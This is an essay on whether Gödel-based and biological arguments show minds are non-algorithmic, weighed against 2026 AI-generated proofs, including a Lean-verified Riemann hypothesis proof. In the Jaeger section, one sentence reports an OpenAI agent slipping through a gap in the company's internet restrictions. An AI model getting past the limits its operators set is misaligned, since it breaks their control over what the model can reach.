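*On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (Krajewski, 2020) rejects both Lucas's and Penrose's versions of the argument. Krajewski agrees with Gödel and other leading logicians that the theorems alone do not imply that minds are more than machines. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that it can never solve.

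Penrose's account also needs a physical process in the brain that no computation can reproduce, and he thinks that finding it will require an extension of quantum physics. *Artificial intelligence, human cognition, and conscious supremacy* (Mogi, 2024) describes the proposal he developed with Stuart Hameroff, which places this process in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. Critics reply that living tissue is generally too warm for the quantum effects the proposal requires. Even if Penrose is right about brains, his theory gives no reason to credit language models with the same ability. They run on chips designed to carry out exact digital operations, and he uses his argument to deny that computers can understand anything.

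### Three statements that cannot all be true

The argument becomes relevant to language models when a model succeeds at something that people thought required special insight. These three statements then conflict:

- The task needs insight that no algorithm has.
- The model did the task.
- The model is an algorithm.

The evidence that the model is an algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that the task needs non-algorithmic insight. Engineers have every instruction that produces the answer, and a clerk could in principle carry them out. When researchers have traced how a network reaches an answer, as with modular addition, they have found ordinary procedures that nobody had programmed. A program that does a task is a method for doing it, even if nobody can explain how the program works. It therefore removes a common reason for believing that the task needs non-algorithmic insight, which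 is that nobody has found a method.

People have generally reasoned this way about earlier machines. Mogi notes that they stopped regarding chess and Go as uniquely human once Deep Blue and AlphaZero had beaten the champions. He defines uniquely human tasks as those that no AI system can do, so the set shrinks with every new AI ability. He admits that people may be raising the standard to protect their self-esteem.

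Mogi's own proposal, "conscious supremacy", is that consciousness lets the brain do some computations in seconds or minutes that would take an unconscious system impractically long. His candidates include handling unfamiliar situations and combining many kinds of sensory information in one decision. He says these tasks are computable in principle, so researchers can test the proposal by building systems that attempt them, but it does not support the claim that minds are non-algorithmic in the formal sense.

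When a task has infinitely many cases, a model's success on some of them shows little about the whole task. For example, if a model correctly judged whether each of a thousand difficult programs halts, that would show that those thousand answers did not need uncomputable insight. It would not show that the halting problem is computable or that the model could solve it for every program.

One can also deny that the model did the task. It may have found the answer in its training text, a person may have supplied the main idea, or the answer may be wrong.

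### Jaeger's three differences

Some writers hold that minds are more than algorithms but deny that language models are. Jaeger (2023) argues this from biology in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. He defines algorithms broadly enough to include procedures that use chance or never stop, so his definition covers language models. He thinks living things differ from all algorithms in three ways.

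Living things make themselves. A cell produces the enzymes and membranes that let it keep producing them. In Jaeger's view, this gives the cell a goal of its own, staying alive, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from someone else.

Living things also have no separation between software and hardware. The same program can run on many different computers, but a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only after folding into shape in conditions that the whole cell maintains.

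Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger calls a large world, where information is scarce and most problems are ill-defined. An algorithm starts with a defined problem and a defined set of possible solutions, but an organism first has to work out what is relevant. Jaeger argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because choosing what to consider is itself a search, which needs its own choice of what to consider, and so on for ever.

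Jaeger's example of a bacterium makes this last argument less convincing. The bacterium copes through evolved mechanisms that distinguish nutrients from toxins, and a program can imitate such mechanisms. Training could similarly give a language model habits of attending to what usually matters. Jaeger can still reply that food matters to the bacterium and nothing matters to the program, but this difference in what is at stake doesn't make the bacterium's behaviour uncomputable.

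Jaeger lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks that algorithms can have at most three (reasoning, problem solving and some learning). He counts "intricate mathematical proofs" among the tasks at which algorithms outperform people, so a model that proves theorems doesn't contradict his view.

Jaeger predicts that algorithms will not set their own goals, use common sense, deal with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know. Researchers could test some of this by giving a model a badly framed problem and seeing whether it notices and reframes it, although Jaeger might call a success mimicry. The prediction about goals is much harder to test, because he defines a system's own goals as those that come from its self-manufacture. If a model chose its own research problems for a year, he could still trace that behaviour to its training.

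Jaeger also thought it extremely unlikely that a general AI system would run free outside its computing environment. The OpenAI agent that got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions shows that software can get past its intended limits without the kind of independence a cell has. It doesn't refute Jaeger's claim, though, because few people would call the agent generally intelligent.

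His account of emergence contradicts the claim that emergent abilities make language models non-algorithmic. He accepts that the models can show weak emergence, but he attributes a stronger kind, in which a system produces new rules for itself, only to living things.

### Porębski and Figura's consistency argument

Porębski and Figura (2025), in *There is no such thing as conscious artificial intelligence*, find it incoherent to treat a few algorithms, such as language models, as special when they work in the same way as other software and rely on the same binary code and semiconductors. Few people suspect a weather forecasting program of being conscious, so by this reasoning they should not suspect a language model either. Porębski and Figura also dismiss models' statements about their own consciousness, because models choose words by probability.

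Porębski and Figura are right that a language model is an algorithm like any other, but this does not establish that it lacks consciousness. Two programs on the same chip can differ in almost everything they do, so someone who thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised could agree with them about algorithms and still reject their conclusion. The argument therefore depends on their further claim that consciousness requires a complex biological substrate.

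Their thesis predicts that no algorithm on a graphics card will be conscious, but not that such an algorithm will fail at any particular task, so a proof by a language model, however impressive, is no evidence against it. We currently have no way to check the prediction, because there is no agreed test for consciousness in machines and Porębski and Figura rule out the models' own testimony.

### The mathematical results of 2026

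Penrose's view is more vulnerable to such proofs, because he used mathematical understanding as his main example of what computers lack. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published proofs from an unreleased model. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* counts 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that many, but not all, of the proofs are also written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

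Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined the claims in more detail a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42 per cent. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so OpenAI claimed results on roughly 9 per cent of them.

Mathematicians soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that more than half of the proofs still had no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly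 serious ones.

Lean removes most doubts about the logic of a proof, but people still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about and that the code matches the written argument. In September, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and published a proof with a Lean version. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code describes a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

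The best-verified result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is about 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that members of the Lean community certified both the statement and the proof the next day. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution, and no human fully understood the proof.

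People contributed to some of these results, so "the model did the task" is only partly true of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement and looked for a substitute for a technique that does not work for whole numbers. He says he found one, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long it had to be. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) also notes that the Navier-Stokes paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and models. But it would be hard to argue that people supplied all the insight in Alpöge's proof, because he, its main author, credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet expert in them.

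### What the proofs imply for Penrose

If a model did find one of the verified proofs largely by itself, then finding that proof required nothing uncomputable. Logicians could have established this without a language model, because a program could generate every possible text in order of length, pass each one to Lean's checker, and eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. That search would take far too long in practice, even for proofs much shorter than the Riemann one, because there are too many texts to try. The models found proofs within hours or weeks, which is good evidence against the idea that only human insight can narrow the search enough to be practical.

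The Lean-verified results are much weaker evidence against the Lucas-Penrose argument, which concerns sentences that a given system cannot prove. If Lean's logic is consistent, its Gödel sentence has no Lean proof, so none of these results is the kind of truth Lucas and Penrose had in mind. The results also don't show how people find proofs. A calculator and a child can both multiply 12 by 7, but the calculator's success doesn't show how the child does it.

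Penrose has also mentioned creativity. Windows Central's *Nobel laureate Sir Roger Penrose claims "AI will not be conscious"* quotes him as saying that AI devices will not be conscious "unless they bring new ideas". The mathematician Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, said in October 2026 that AI had solved problems but had not developed a new theory, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Peter Scholze will Lösung mathematischer Probleme nicht der KI überlassen* (2026). He said this before the Riemann proof, and mathematicians must understand the proof before they can judge how new its ideas are.

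Choosing which problems matter may also be part of understanding, as the blogger ejhong suggests in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*. Here too the evidence is incomplete. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect OpenAI's model posed some of its own problems, because they doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question about this. Researchers could test the ability directly by asking experts to rate problems without knowing whether a person or a model had chosen them. If the models did well, they would still be algorithms, and the same three statements would conflict again.

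A language model, like a mathematician, can write out Gödel's reasoning about Lean's logic and conclude that the logic's Gödel sentence is true. Both conclusions depend on the belief that the logic is consistent. Penrose would say that only the mathematician understands why the sentence is true. But nobody can tell from the written answer whether the writer understood it, because a short program could print the Gödel sentence of any system it receives, followed by the words "is true".
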